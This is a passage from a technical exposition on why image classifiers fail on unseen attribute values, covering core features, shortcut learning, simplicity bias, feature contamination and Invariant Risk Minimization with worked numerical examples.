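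A rule that requires at least two of the three traits still works for every breed. Having at least two is itself a property of an image, and it satisfies the first definition because it is true of all dogs in training and test. Family resemblance therefore does not rule out core features, as long as they can be combinations of simpler ones.

But allowing combinations of attributes makes the existence of core features almost trivial. Whenever an image determines its label, the output of a perfect classifier counts as a core feature, because it is always "dog" for dogs. In practice, the training breeds also need to contain enough information to find the right combination. In the example, "drooping ears" and "two of the three" fit the training data equally well if no other animal there has drooping ears. Adding lop-eared rabbits would rule out "drooping ears".

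The members of some categories have even less in common visually. WordNet, the database of word meanings used to organise the ImageNet classes, lists both umbrellas and roofs as "coverings". Santurkar and colleagues removed such groupings and rearranged the hierarchy by appearance. Their benchmark classes therefore group objects by appearance, and results may not carry over to categories defined by function.

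### Core over which values?

A feature $c$ is core over a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ if $P_e(y \mid c)$ is the same for every $e$ in $\mathcal{E}$. Adding an environment can remove core features but can never add one. For example, suppose each environment consists of one breed of dog and the same collection of smooth-haired cats. If the training breeds are poodles and wire-haired terriers, a rough coat identifies dogs perfectly in both environments, so it is a core feature. It stops being core when we add an environment with Dalmatians, which have smooth coats, and we could not have learned this from the first two environments.

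Peters and colleagues built their statistical method around the same dependence. It tests every set of predictors for a stable relation to the target and keeps only the predictors found in every set that passes. With a single environment, the empty set passes, so the method identifies no causes. As environments are added, more sets fail, and the remaining sets can have more predictors in common. Under the method's assumptions, the chance of identifying a false cause stays below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%, however few environments there are.

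That caution would be useful for images, but the method is hard to apply to them. With 20 predictors, it already has to test over a million sets, and an image has thousands of pixels. Its guarantee also doesn't cover interventions on the target, and replacing poodles with Dalmatians arguably changes the target.

The range of values is partly a matter of choice. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen ask whether grey is an integral part of being an elephant, and mention a children's book about Elmer, a patchwork elephant whom readers recognise despite his colours. They trained a small network to distinguish elephants from horses, using a training set that included greyscale copies of 250 elephant pictures. Its error was 24% on ordinary photographs and 52%, no better than guessing, on photographs altered to show reddish-brown elephants and grey horses. When they trained a network on the same images but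 also penalised any difference in score between a copy and its original, the error was 30% on both tests.

Grey therefore helped the model classify natural elephants but was harmful over the wider range. Treating it as style lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 6 percentage points, though with 414 test images some of that difference may be chance. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on which elephants the model will have to classify.

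We can often describe the range of backgrounds in advance and argue that the animal looks much the same across it. The range of breeds is harder to specify, because a new breed may differ in a trait that all earlier ones shared. A claim that a feature is core to "dog" is therefore incomplete without the range of dogs it covers.

A natural reply to these doubts is that human annotators lost little accuracy on the unseen subclasses in Santurkar and colleagues' study, so people must have usable cues for these classes. But we can't tell from their accuracy which cues they used. They might have used one trait that all the subclasses share, a combination of several traits, or prior knowledge of animals. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could hide the animal's muzzle, ears or outline in turn and see which change makes people fail.

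## Why a classifier that relies on attributes fails on new ones

A classifier trained on photographs of cows and camels on grass and sand will still classify a photograph of a cow on snow, often confidently. The factorisation from Bayes' theorem shows how little the training data supports its answer.

### Deriving the factorisation

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a label $y$ for an input $x$:

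$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)} \cdot P(y).$$

Since $x$ consists of core features and an attribute value, $P(x \mid y)$ is the same as $P(x_{\text{core}}, a \mid y)$. The probability of two things together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first:

$$P(x_{\text{core}}, a \mid y) = P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)\, P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}), \qquad P(x_{\text{core}}, a) = P(x_{\text{core}})\, P(a \mid x_{\text{core}}).$$

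Substituting both lines into Bayes' theorem and pairing up the terms gives the factorisation from the discussion of core features:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The first and last factors multiply to $P(y \mid x_{\text{core}})$, the probability of the label given the core features alone. The middle ratio therefore contains everything that the attribute contributes. Writing $r_y$ for this ratio, we get

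$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x_{\text{core}}) \cdot r_y.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the attribute makes no difference. Yang and colleagues point out that this is the case for any attribute that is independent of the label, so in their framework only attributes correlated with the label can bias a classifier. (Strictly, the independence has to hold among inputs with the same core features.)

If no training image of any class shows snow, the numerator of the ratio is zero for every label. The denominator is an average of those numerators, so it is zero too, and the ratio is 0/0. The only remaining constraint is that the probabilities of the labels must add up to one:

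$$\sum_y P(y \mid x_{\text{core}})\, r_y = 1.$$

Suppose the core features of an image give a probability of 0.9 for "cow" and 0.1 for "camel", and the classifier accounts for a snowy background by multiplying each probability by a ratio. Many pairs of ratios keep the sum of the probabilities at 1. A ratio of 1 for both labels leaves the probability of "cow" at 0.9, while ratios of 0 for "cow" and 10 for "camel" raise the probability of "camel" to 1. Both pairs fit the training data equally well because no training image shows snow. If snow is equally common behind both animals in the test data, whatever the animals look like, the correct ratio is 1 for both labels, but the training loss does not favour that value.

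The same gap appears in Yang and colleagues' summary of the four basic shifts. For spurious correlation and the two kinds of imbalance, they give a formula for the direction in which the classifier's probabilities will be wrong. For attribute generalisation, they state only that the model must generalise to the unseen values. The direction of the error in that case depends on the model's architecture and training.

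### A background cue that outweighs the animal

Suppose a model reduces each photograph of a cow or camel to two numbers. The core cue $z$ is $+1$ if the animal looks like a cow and $-1$ if it looks like a camel, and it agrees with the label 90% of the time. The background cue $b$ is $+1$ for grass, which suggests a cow, and $-1$ for sand, which suggests a camel, and it agrees with the label 95% of the time. Cows and camels are equally common, and the two cues are independent given the label.

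Logistic regression is a linear model that adds up the evidence from each cue. With plenty of training data, ERM gives each cue a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds that it is right. That is $\ln(0.90/0.10) = \ln 9 = 2.197$ for the animal and $\ln(0.95/0.05) = \ln 19 = 2.944$ for the background:

$$\text{score} = 2.197\,z + 2.944\,b, \qquad P(\text{cow}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{score}}}.$$

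The model answers "cow" if the score is positive. Now suppose that snow, being pale and not at all green, gives $b = -0.9$.

| Photograph | $z$ | $b$ | Score | Probability of "cow" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Typical cow on grass | +1 | +1 | 5.141 | 0.994 |
| Typical cow on sand | +1 | −1 | −0.747 | 0.32 |
| Typical cow on snow | +1 | −0.9 | −0.453 | 0.39 |
| Cow that looks like a camel, on snow | −1 | −0.9 | −4.847 | 0.008 |

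When the cues disagree, the background determines the prediction because it has the larger weight. The model's accuracy on data like the training data is therefore 95%, the same as using the background alone, and the animal affects only the confidence. On snow, the model labels every animal a camel. It gets every camel right and every cow wrong, for 50% accuracy on a balanced set of snowy photographs. A model that used only the core cue would get 90%.

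The size of the failure depends on where snow falls on the background scale. If snow's $b$ is between $-0.746$ and $+0.746$, the core cue outweighs the background and accuracy on snow is 90%. The size of the failure also depends on the form of the model. In training, $b$ is always $-1$ or $+1$, and cubing changes neither value, so replacing $2.944\,b$ with $2.944\,b^3$ would not change the prediction for any training image. The training data therefore give no basis for choosing between the two models. But with the cubed term, the typical cow on snow would score $2.197 - 2.146 = 0.051$, and accuracy on snow would rise from 50% to 90%.

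### A cue that never varies in training

A developer might try to fix the model by reweighting the training images so that cows and camels are equally common on each background. The background then carries no information about the label, so its weight becomes 0 and the score is $2.197\,z$. With only these two cues, accuracy on snow is now 90%.

Real photographs contain many more cues. Add one, $s$, that measures glare from the ground and is 0 in every training image but 3 on snow. Gradient descent trains the model by repeatedly moving each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. For the usual loss in logistic regression, the gradient for the weight on $s$ from one image is

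$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_s} = (p - t)\,s,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of "cow", and $t$ is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel. Since $s$ is 0, so is the gradient, and the weight stays at its random starting value. If that value is $-0.9$, a typical cow on snow scores

$$2.197 - 0.9 \times 3 = 2.197 - 2.7 = -0.503,$$

and the model again calls every animal on snow a camel. With a starting value of $+0.9$, it would call every one a cow. Any starting value between $-0.732$ and $+0.732$ would be harmless.

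A single starting weight of $-0.9$ is unusually large, but many small weights can together have the same effect. Suppose 100 cues are all 0 in training and 3 on snow, and their starting weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Their combined contribution to the score on snow has a standard deviation of 3, so its absolute value exceeds 2.197 in about 46% of random starts.

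*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports a similar result for a medical classifier. The researchers trained several copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed. They then tested the copies on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The copies' performance varied more on that camera than on the standard test set. Two of them had almost identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. The seed affected more than the starting weights of unused cues, so the experiment doesn't confirm that those weights caused the variation. It shows that arbitrary details of training can matter more for an unseen attribute value than for familiar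 ones.

### Weight decay and deep networks

Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, removes the fault in the linear model. With a learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, each step changes the weight on glare to

$$w_s \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_s - \eta \cdot 0.$$

If each step shrinks a weight of $-0.9$ by 0.1%, the weight reaches the harmless range after about 200 steps and then continues towards zero. Starting the weight at exactly zero would also work.

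Neural networks share part of this problem. Most of them contain ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) gives a small example with a unit that switches on only for inputs larger than any in the training data. Like the weight on glare, this unit gets no gradient, and weight decay would shrink its weights too.

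But a deep network can also respond to snow through weights that it needs to classify the training images. Suppose one of its filters detects pale patches, which helps it recognise camels' coats. A convolutional network applies each filter everywhere in an image, so snow activates this one too, perhaps more strongly than any camel did. Weight decay won't remove the filter, because removing it would increase the training loss.

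A ReLU network also doesn't automatically become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. It divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. The outermost regions are unbounded, so the score can keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) credits Hein and colleagues with showing that such networks can therefore be arbitrarily confident far from the data. It also warns that people often overstate related results, which apply specifically to ReLU networks. A snowy photograph is not arbitrarily far from other photographs, since its pixels lie in the same brightness range. The result means we can't count on low confidence as a warning, but it doesn't predict which mistake a network will make on snow.

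### Shortcut learning

The linear model relied on the background because the background was the better predictor in training. Networks also rely on attributes that predict the label no better than the core features do. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the training distribution but fails under other conditions. The usual test, on held-out images from the same source, cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule because both do well on it.

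One experiment illustrates this failure with 4,000 simple images, each containing a star or a moon. In training, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter and the moons in the other two. In the test, both shapes could appear anywhere. A network with three fully connected layers classified all the training images correctly but only 51.0% of the test images, about what a rule based on location alone would score. A convolutional network trained on the same images scored 100% on both sets.

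This is a case of attribute generalisation because each location was missing from the training data for one of the two classes. The two networks differed only in their architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that convolutional networks can't use location as a shortcut. Their network averaged its features over all positions in the image before the final layer, which removes most of the information about location. This solution depends on knowing in advance that location is irrelevant. No comparable design removes the difference between grass and snow while keeping what distinguishes a cow from a camel.

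Geirhos and colleagues describe a shortcut in real medical data. A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible in the scan. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, identifying the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia fairly well. In terms of the factorisation, the hospital is the attribute, and the network had learned a ratio for each hospital in the training data but had none for a new hospital.

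Geirhos and colleagues argue that architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method together determine which rule a network learns. They say that networks learn the easiest solution, but acknowledge that it is hard to say what makes a solution easy. They also note that the most common loss function tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

### Simplicity bias

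*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how easy, or "simple", a feature is in artificial data by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. If all cows have positive values and all camels negative ones, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in seven bands along the scale, the boundary needs six.

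Their best-known experiment used images with a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck, so either half of an image was enough to predict its label. Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 of these images all reached 100% accuracy. Their scores hardly changed when the researchers replaced the vehicles at random, but had no relation to the label once the digits were replaced instead. The networks had not used the photographs, even though one of the same architectures could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on that task alone.

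The bias remained when the simple feature was the worse predictor. In another dataset, a feature needing one cut predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, while several seven-band features each did so 100% of the time. Fully connected networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. When the researchers randomised the simple feature, accuracy fell to about 50%. When trained on data without that feature, the same networks learned to use the others and reached 100%. Shah and colleagues had searched over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the result.

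They also proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, using data with a one-cut feature and a three-band feature. After training, the weights on the one-cut feature were larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and the weights on the three-band feature had barely moved from their starting values. The symmetry of the three-band feature helps explain this. One class is in the middle band and the other is in the two outer bands, so moving away from the middle in either direction makes the outer class more likely, and the first gradients on that feature nearly cancel. By the time the network can combine several units to separate the bands, training on the one-cut feature has already reduced the loss to almost nothing.

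Applying these results to photographs requires assuming that backgrounds are simpler than animals, which Shah and colleagues present only as a hypothesis. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because their features are easier to specify. The bias is also less extreme in at least some realistic images. The Waterbirds networks that Kirichenko's team studied had learned a good deal about the birds, even though the background predicted the label well.

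Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that the bias exists but shows that it depends on the training method. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the part of a network's score that came from spurious features settled much faster than the part from core features. The paper also proves that a simplified model learns spurious features faster early in training if they are strong enough relative to the core ones. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used the same images of digits and vehicles as the earlier work and found networks that did use the vehicles.

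The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, also matters. Shah and colleagues mainly used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method. According to *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained with Adam, a popular alternative, learned more varied features and did better on several datasets with spurious correlations. Adam does not always prevent the problem, since Geirhos and colleagues had used it to train the network that classified stars and moons by location. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns different features at more similar rates. The networks classified digits in images that also contained a misleading pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright. A bias towards simple or dominant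 features is therefore harmful only when the attribute is simpler or more dominant than the feature that defines the class.

The amount of training data can change which features a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to compressing the training labels into as few bits as possible. The total cost of a model $p$ on $N$ examples, leaving out a term that is the same for all models, is

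$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label due to its imperfect predictions. The first term matters most when there are few examples and the second when there are many. The table shows the total cost for three models with invented values of $L$ and $D$.

| Model | $L$ | $D$ | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
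|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Background only | 100 | 0.30 | 400 | 3,100 | 300,100 |
| Animal only | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 | 1,500 | 51,000 |
| Animal and details of each location | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With up to 3,600 training examples, the model with the shortest total description length uses only the background. From 3,600 to 180,000 it uses only the animal, and beyond that it uses details of the individual locations. More data therefore improves performance at new locations at first and then worsens it, because details of the training locations don't help at a new one.

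Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to decide whether coloured handwritten digits were below or above 5. Colour was a simple but unreliable cue. A watermark in the last column of pixels showed which environment an image came from, but a network had to memorise many random patterns to use it. As the training set grew, the networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts.

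This qualifies the remark by Geirhos and colleagues that shortcuts rarely disappear with more data. A larger dataset can make a network stop using a shortcut if the core feature predicts the training labels better. In the images of stars and moons, location predicts the label perfectly, so $D$ is zero for the shortcut and no amount of similar data would favour shape. Arjovsky's cows and camels are an intermediate case, because the few cows on sand make the animal itself useful for prediction, but a network may still use the background if the two together predict the label better.

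### Feature contamination

Both shortcut learning and the standard account of simplicity bias involve attributes that help to predict the training labels. Balancing the groups stops the attributes from helping, but networks can still do worse on some groups. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias produced such gaps in balanced data without obvious shortcuts, because some groups were harder for the model than others.

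Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Contamination* that a network can learn background features even when they have no correlation with the label. In their mathematical model, the core features predict the label perfectly and are geometrically separate from the background features. In training, each background feature takes values between 0 and 1 whatever the label; in the test, it takes values between −1 and 0. Every background value in the test except zero is therefore missing from the training data of every class.

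The cause is that ReLU units come to specialise in one class. Consider a unit that supports the answer "cow" and is active for 90% of cows and 10% of camels. Only images that activate the unit affect its weights. Cows push its weight on each feature up in proportion to the value of the feature, and camels push it down. Suppose the background brightness averages 0.5 for both animals and is unrelated to whether the unit is active. With equal numbers of cows and camels, the average push is

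$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.225 - 0.025 = 0.2.$$

The unit's weight on brightness therefore grows, even though brightness is unrelated to the label. In a linear network, every image affects every unit, so the two terms would both be 0.25 and cancel. Zhang and colleagues proved that linear networks avoid the problem for this reason, whereas ReLU networks have it even with weight decay.

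The unwanted weights do little harm as long as the background stays in its usual range. Suppose the core features contribute 1 to a unit's input and the background contributes 0.5, so the unit outputs 1.5. If a new background contributes −1.2 instead, the total is negative and the unit outputs zero. The network then loses the evidence from the core features. In the proof, the loss on training data approaches zero while the loss on test data does not.

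In the factorisation, an attribute unrelated to the label has a ratio of 1, so it drops out of the ideal classifier for the training distribution. A trained network can match that classifier on familiar backgrounds and still have weights that affect its output on new ones, so the factorisation doesn't guarantee that the network ignores the attribute.

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to imitate six large pretrained models that already performed well on shifted data. These teachers included versions of CLIP, which had learned from images and their captions. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher but started from random weights, and learned to reproduce the teacher's features on the training images. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to each network's features and tested it on eight datasets with shifts.

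The students did about as well as their teachers on images from the training distribution but fell well behind them on shifted images. Zhang and colleagues measured how much better each network did on shifted images than an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy. The students closed only about half the gap between ordinary networks and the teachers on the five datasets based on ImageNet. They did even worse on iWildCam's new camera locations and on DomainNet, which contains different styles of image such as sketches.

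Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain the difference, since any in the teachers' features should affect both networks similarly. Feature contamination is one possible explanation, and they found that units in the students did specialise in a few classes. A simpler possibility is that the students learned to match their teachers' features only on the training images, and many different networks can produce the same features on those images but different ones on sketches or new locations. The teachers had seen far more varied images, so their features on unfamiliar inputs were based on more evidence. The experiment shows that having good features on the training images is not enough to generalise, but it doesn't establish how much of the failure is due to contamination.

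A more direct test added red background pixels to CIFAR-10 images. The colour was unrelated to the label, yet visualisations showed that the features a ResNet learned from these images differed clearly in colour from those learned from the originals. This suggests that deep networks also learn irrelevant backgrounds, though the visualisations do not measure how much this reduces accuracy. The proof covers only two-layer networks with two classes and a fixed output layer, although simulations with other activation functions and with adaptive optimisers gave similar results.

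## When core features are required, and when they can be learned

Yang and colleagues state in a single sentence that generalising to unseen attribute values requires learning robust core features. The reasoning behind the claim is presumably this:

1. Test inputs have attribute values that the training data lack.
2. The training data do not determine how predictions should depend on those values.
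3. Any dependence on them is therefore uncontrolled.
4. Only a predictor that relies on features with a stable relation to the label is safe.
5. A classifier therefore has to learn the core features.

The opening statement is true by definition, but the rest needs qualifying. First, the argument requires a predictor that uses only the core features, and learning those features does not guarantee this. The Waterbirds networks had learned a lot about birds but still did badly on the worst group, because their final layers also gave weight to the background.

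### Two labelling rules that fit the same training data

Suppose the training photographs show cows and camels on grass and sand, and the test photographs show them on snow. Under rule A, the right label is always the animal in the picture. Rule B gives the same labels as rule A on grass and sand, so the two rules agree on every training photograph, but it swaps cow and camel on snow.

If a classifier gets a fraction $e$ of the snowy photographs wrong under rule A, it gets exactly those photographs right under rule B and all the others wrong:

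$$\text{error}_A + \text{error}_B = e + (1 - e) = 1.$$

At least one of the two errors is therefore 50% or more. A better algorithm or more photographs on grass and sand would not change this, because the training data are identical under both rules. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that no learner using only source data can guarantee a low error in a region without source data if the labels there are unconstrained. Unlabelled photographs of animals on snow do not help either, since they also look the same under both rules. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of what unlabelled data can achieve, gives the same intuition for several impossibility theorems.

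The worst-case error is 100%, not just 50%. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that for any classifier there is a possible test environment whose labels are the opposite of its answers.

Rule B is absurd for cows and camels because we know that snow does not change an animal's species, but we did not learn this from the training photographs. In other cases, an equivalent rule is more plausible. For example, a bright spot might be a lesion in images from one scanner and an artefact in images from another.

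The example also shows that relying on the animal alone can fail, because under rule B a classifier that does so is wrong on every snowy photograph. Relying on the animal is safe only if its relation to the label is the same on snow as on grass and sand. The definition of a core feature includes this condition, so relying on core features means assuming that they exist and that the attribute values seen in training are enough to identify them.

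Even when the training data do not determine the dependence, a developer can control it through the model's design or added assumptions. The convolutional network that classified stars and moons in new locations succeeded because its design removed most of the information about location. Mahajan and colleagues obtain guarantees for unseen combinations of known values by assuming that label and attribute contribute separate terms.

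### When relying on an attribute does no harm

Ahuja and colleagues use a small example to show when a classifier can safely rely on an attribute. It resembles the earlier model of cows and camels, with a core cue $z$ and a background cue $b$ that are each $+1$ or $-1$ in training, but here $z$ always matches the label and $b$ usually does. A linear classifier calculates

$$\text{score} = w_z z + w_b b$$

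and answers "cow" if the score is positive. Every classifier with $w_z > |w_b|$ classifies all the training images correctly, because the background can never outweigh the animal. Take $w_z = 1$ and $w_b = 0.5$. This classifier clearly relies on the background, but as long as $b$ remains $+1$ or $-1$ it makes no mistakes, even if every cow in the test stands on sand.

New background values can cause the classifier to make errors, as snow did with the earlier model. A camel with $b = 3$ scores $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$, so the classifier labels it a cow. The classifier is correct while $b$ stays between $-2$ and $2$. Lowering $w_b$ to 0.1 would widen this range to between $-10$ and $10$, but only $w_b = 0$ gives correct labels for every value of $b$.

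Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. They assume that the label depends only on the core features, apart from a fixed rate of random errors, and that a gap separates the core features of the two classes. They also assume that the core features at test time stay within their training support, the set of values that the training distribution can produce. If the combinations of core features and attributes also stay within the training support, ERM reaches the lowest possible error, and some of its solutions rely on attributes. If the attributes can leave the training support and take arbitrary values, no classifier that relies on them reaches the lowest error in every environment.

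This is the closest thing to a proof of Yang and colleagues' claim, but it applies to a guarantee over all possible attribute values. If a developer only needs the classifier to work on snow, it is enough that snow shifts the score by less than the animal does. That shift depends on how snow affects the features that the network computes. A background might change those features much more or much less than a person would expect from how it looks.

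### When the core features take new values

The theorem's requirement that core features stay within their training support is strong. Ahuja and colleagues prove that without it, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success in linear classification, however many training environments there are. If a gap separates the two classes in training, several boundaries fit through it, and any could be the true one. When two of these boundaries give a new example different labels, either label could be correct.

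In the earlier example of muzzle length, any cut-off between 3 and 6 centimetres separated the training dogs from the cats. The classifier would label a new breed with a 4-centimetre muzzle a dog if the cut-off were 3.5 centimetres and a cat if it were 5. It uses only the right feature, but it can still be wrong.

The theorem therefore applies differently to new backgrounds and new breeds, because a new background can leave the core features within their training support, while a new breed may take them outside it. If it does, core features are not enough for a guarantee, and we must also assume something about how the class extends beyond the training breeds.

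Regression, the prediction of a number, is easier in this respect. If a core feature is linearly related to the target, measurements over a short range are enough to determine the slope everywhere. In classification, each label only indicates which side of a boundary the example is on.

### Invariant Risk Minimization

Even where a predictor based on core features would be safe, training has to find it among the many predictors that fit the data. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses training data divided into environments, such as photographs from different countries. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between grass and cows varies in strength, but the link between a cow's shape and its label stays the same.

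Their first example has three variables. We can think of them as rainfall $X_1$, the harvest $Y$ and the amount of grain at the market $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

$\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ is normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$. (A negative value means less than usual.) The task is to predict the harvest. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The table gives the best linear weights in each.

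| Predictors | Weights when $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Weights when $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1 | 1 |
| Market | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Rainfall and market | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

ERM on data pooled equally from both environments gives rainfall a weight of 0.0625 and the market a weight of 0.9375. These weights predict well until something else changes the amount of grain at the market. Arjovsky and colleagues consider an environment that sets $X_2$ to a million regardless of the harvest. ERM would predict a harvest of about 937,500, while the prediction from rainfall would be as good as before. Rainfall alone is also the only choice in the table with the same weight in both environments.

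IRM turns this observation into a training objective. It looks for a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier or regression $w$ on top of it:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e.$$

$R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. The sum rewards accurate predictions, and the constraint requires the same $w$ to be the best choice in each environment separately. Always predicting zero would satisfy the constraint in this example, but the sum rules it out because its predictions are poor.

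Solving this problem exactly is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \,|\, w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether the loss in an environment would fall if the multiplier changed slightly. A predictor equal to 0.96 times the market amount gets a penalty, because a smaller multiple would reduce the loss in one environment and a larger one would reduce it in the other. A predictor that uses rainfall with a weight of 1 gets no penalty.

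Methods that minimise the loss in the worst training environment do not solve this problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, such a method reaches a solution for some weighted average of the training environments, so it still uses the market. Its predictions work for noise levels between those in the training data, whereas the invariant prediction also works outside that range.

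*Against All Likelihood* (2026) defends the general idea, partly by arguing that an invariant predictor works well in unseen environments. Its example is a regression, like that of Arjovsky and colleagues, and the guarantee does not hold for classification without the extra conditions on support.

### How many environments IRM needs

IRM's penalty can only detect changes that occur between the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that in a linear regression with $d$ inputs, a representation that keeps $r$ independent features is invariant everywhere if it is invariant across about

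$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

sufficiently diverse environments. With 20 inputs and 10 features, that is 12. They call the result pessimistic. In their experiments with artificial data, two sets of 10 variables and only three environments, IRM estimated the true weights more accurately than ERM in all eight versions of the task. They could not prove a corresponding result for nonlinear models.

For classification, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found an exact threshold. In their model, each example has core features $z_c$ and environmental features $z_e$:

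$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The core features' mean $\mu_c$ is the same in every environment, while the environmental features' mean $\mu_e$ varies. If the input is a linear function of these features and there are more environments ($E$) than environmental features ($d_e$), the best solution to the IRM problem uses only core features, except in some degenerate cases. When $E \leq d_e$ and the environments' means are linearly independent, the best solution uses environmental features.

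Suppose, for example, that there are two environmental features, the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, each with variance 1. Their means for cows are 3 and 1 in one country, and 1 and 3 in another. Camels have the opposite means, with the signs reversed. The best weight for either feature alone differs between the countries, so IRM rejects it. But the sum of the two features has a mean of 4 for cows in both countries, so its best weight is the same in both, and IRM accepts it as invariant. The sum alone classifies 99.8% of photographs correctly, better than many core features would. In a third country, where the means for cows are $-2$ and $-2$, it classifies only 0.2% correctly. Adding that country to the training data would show that the sum is not invariant.

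Photographs have far more than two environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect these features to greatly outnumber the training environments, so most real datasets would have too few environments to meet the threshold.

Their nonlinear result is even more discouraging. They construct a classifier that uses only core features near the training environments and behaves like the ERM solution everywhere else. The ERM-like behaviour barely affects the penalty, because so few training examples fall outside the region where the classifier uses only core features. With 1,000 environmental features and a suitable setting in their formula, that share is below 3 in 100 trillion. In an environment far enough from the training ones, the classifier gives the same answers as ERM on nearly all inputs. If the correlations there are also reversed strongly enough, it misclassifies more than 97%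 of inputs.

This proves that IRM's objective does not exclude such a classifier. It doesn't show that training would find one, since the construction is deliberately awkward and networks may tend towards smoother solutions. But a guarantee against one would have to come from the training procedure, or from environments that roughly cover the possible range. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that ERM could be expected to do just as well with such coverage.

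### Labels that depend only on the object

IRM has a further problem in ordinary image classification. Its best-known test is Coloured MNIST, in which a model decides whether a handwritten digit is below 5. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random, then coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. A model that uses only the digit's shape can reach 75% accuracy in all three, while one that uses only colour gets 80%, 90% and 10%.

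According to Ahuja and colleagues, IRM improves on ERM by 50% on this dataset but does no better than ERM on a version in which the digit contains all the available information about the label. In the original version, colour carries information about the flipped labels that shape doesn't, and the amount varies between environments, so IRM can detect it. When shape determines the label, a classifier that also gives some weight to colour can be perfect in every training environment, so IRM's constraint doesn't rule it out.

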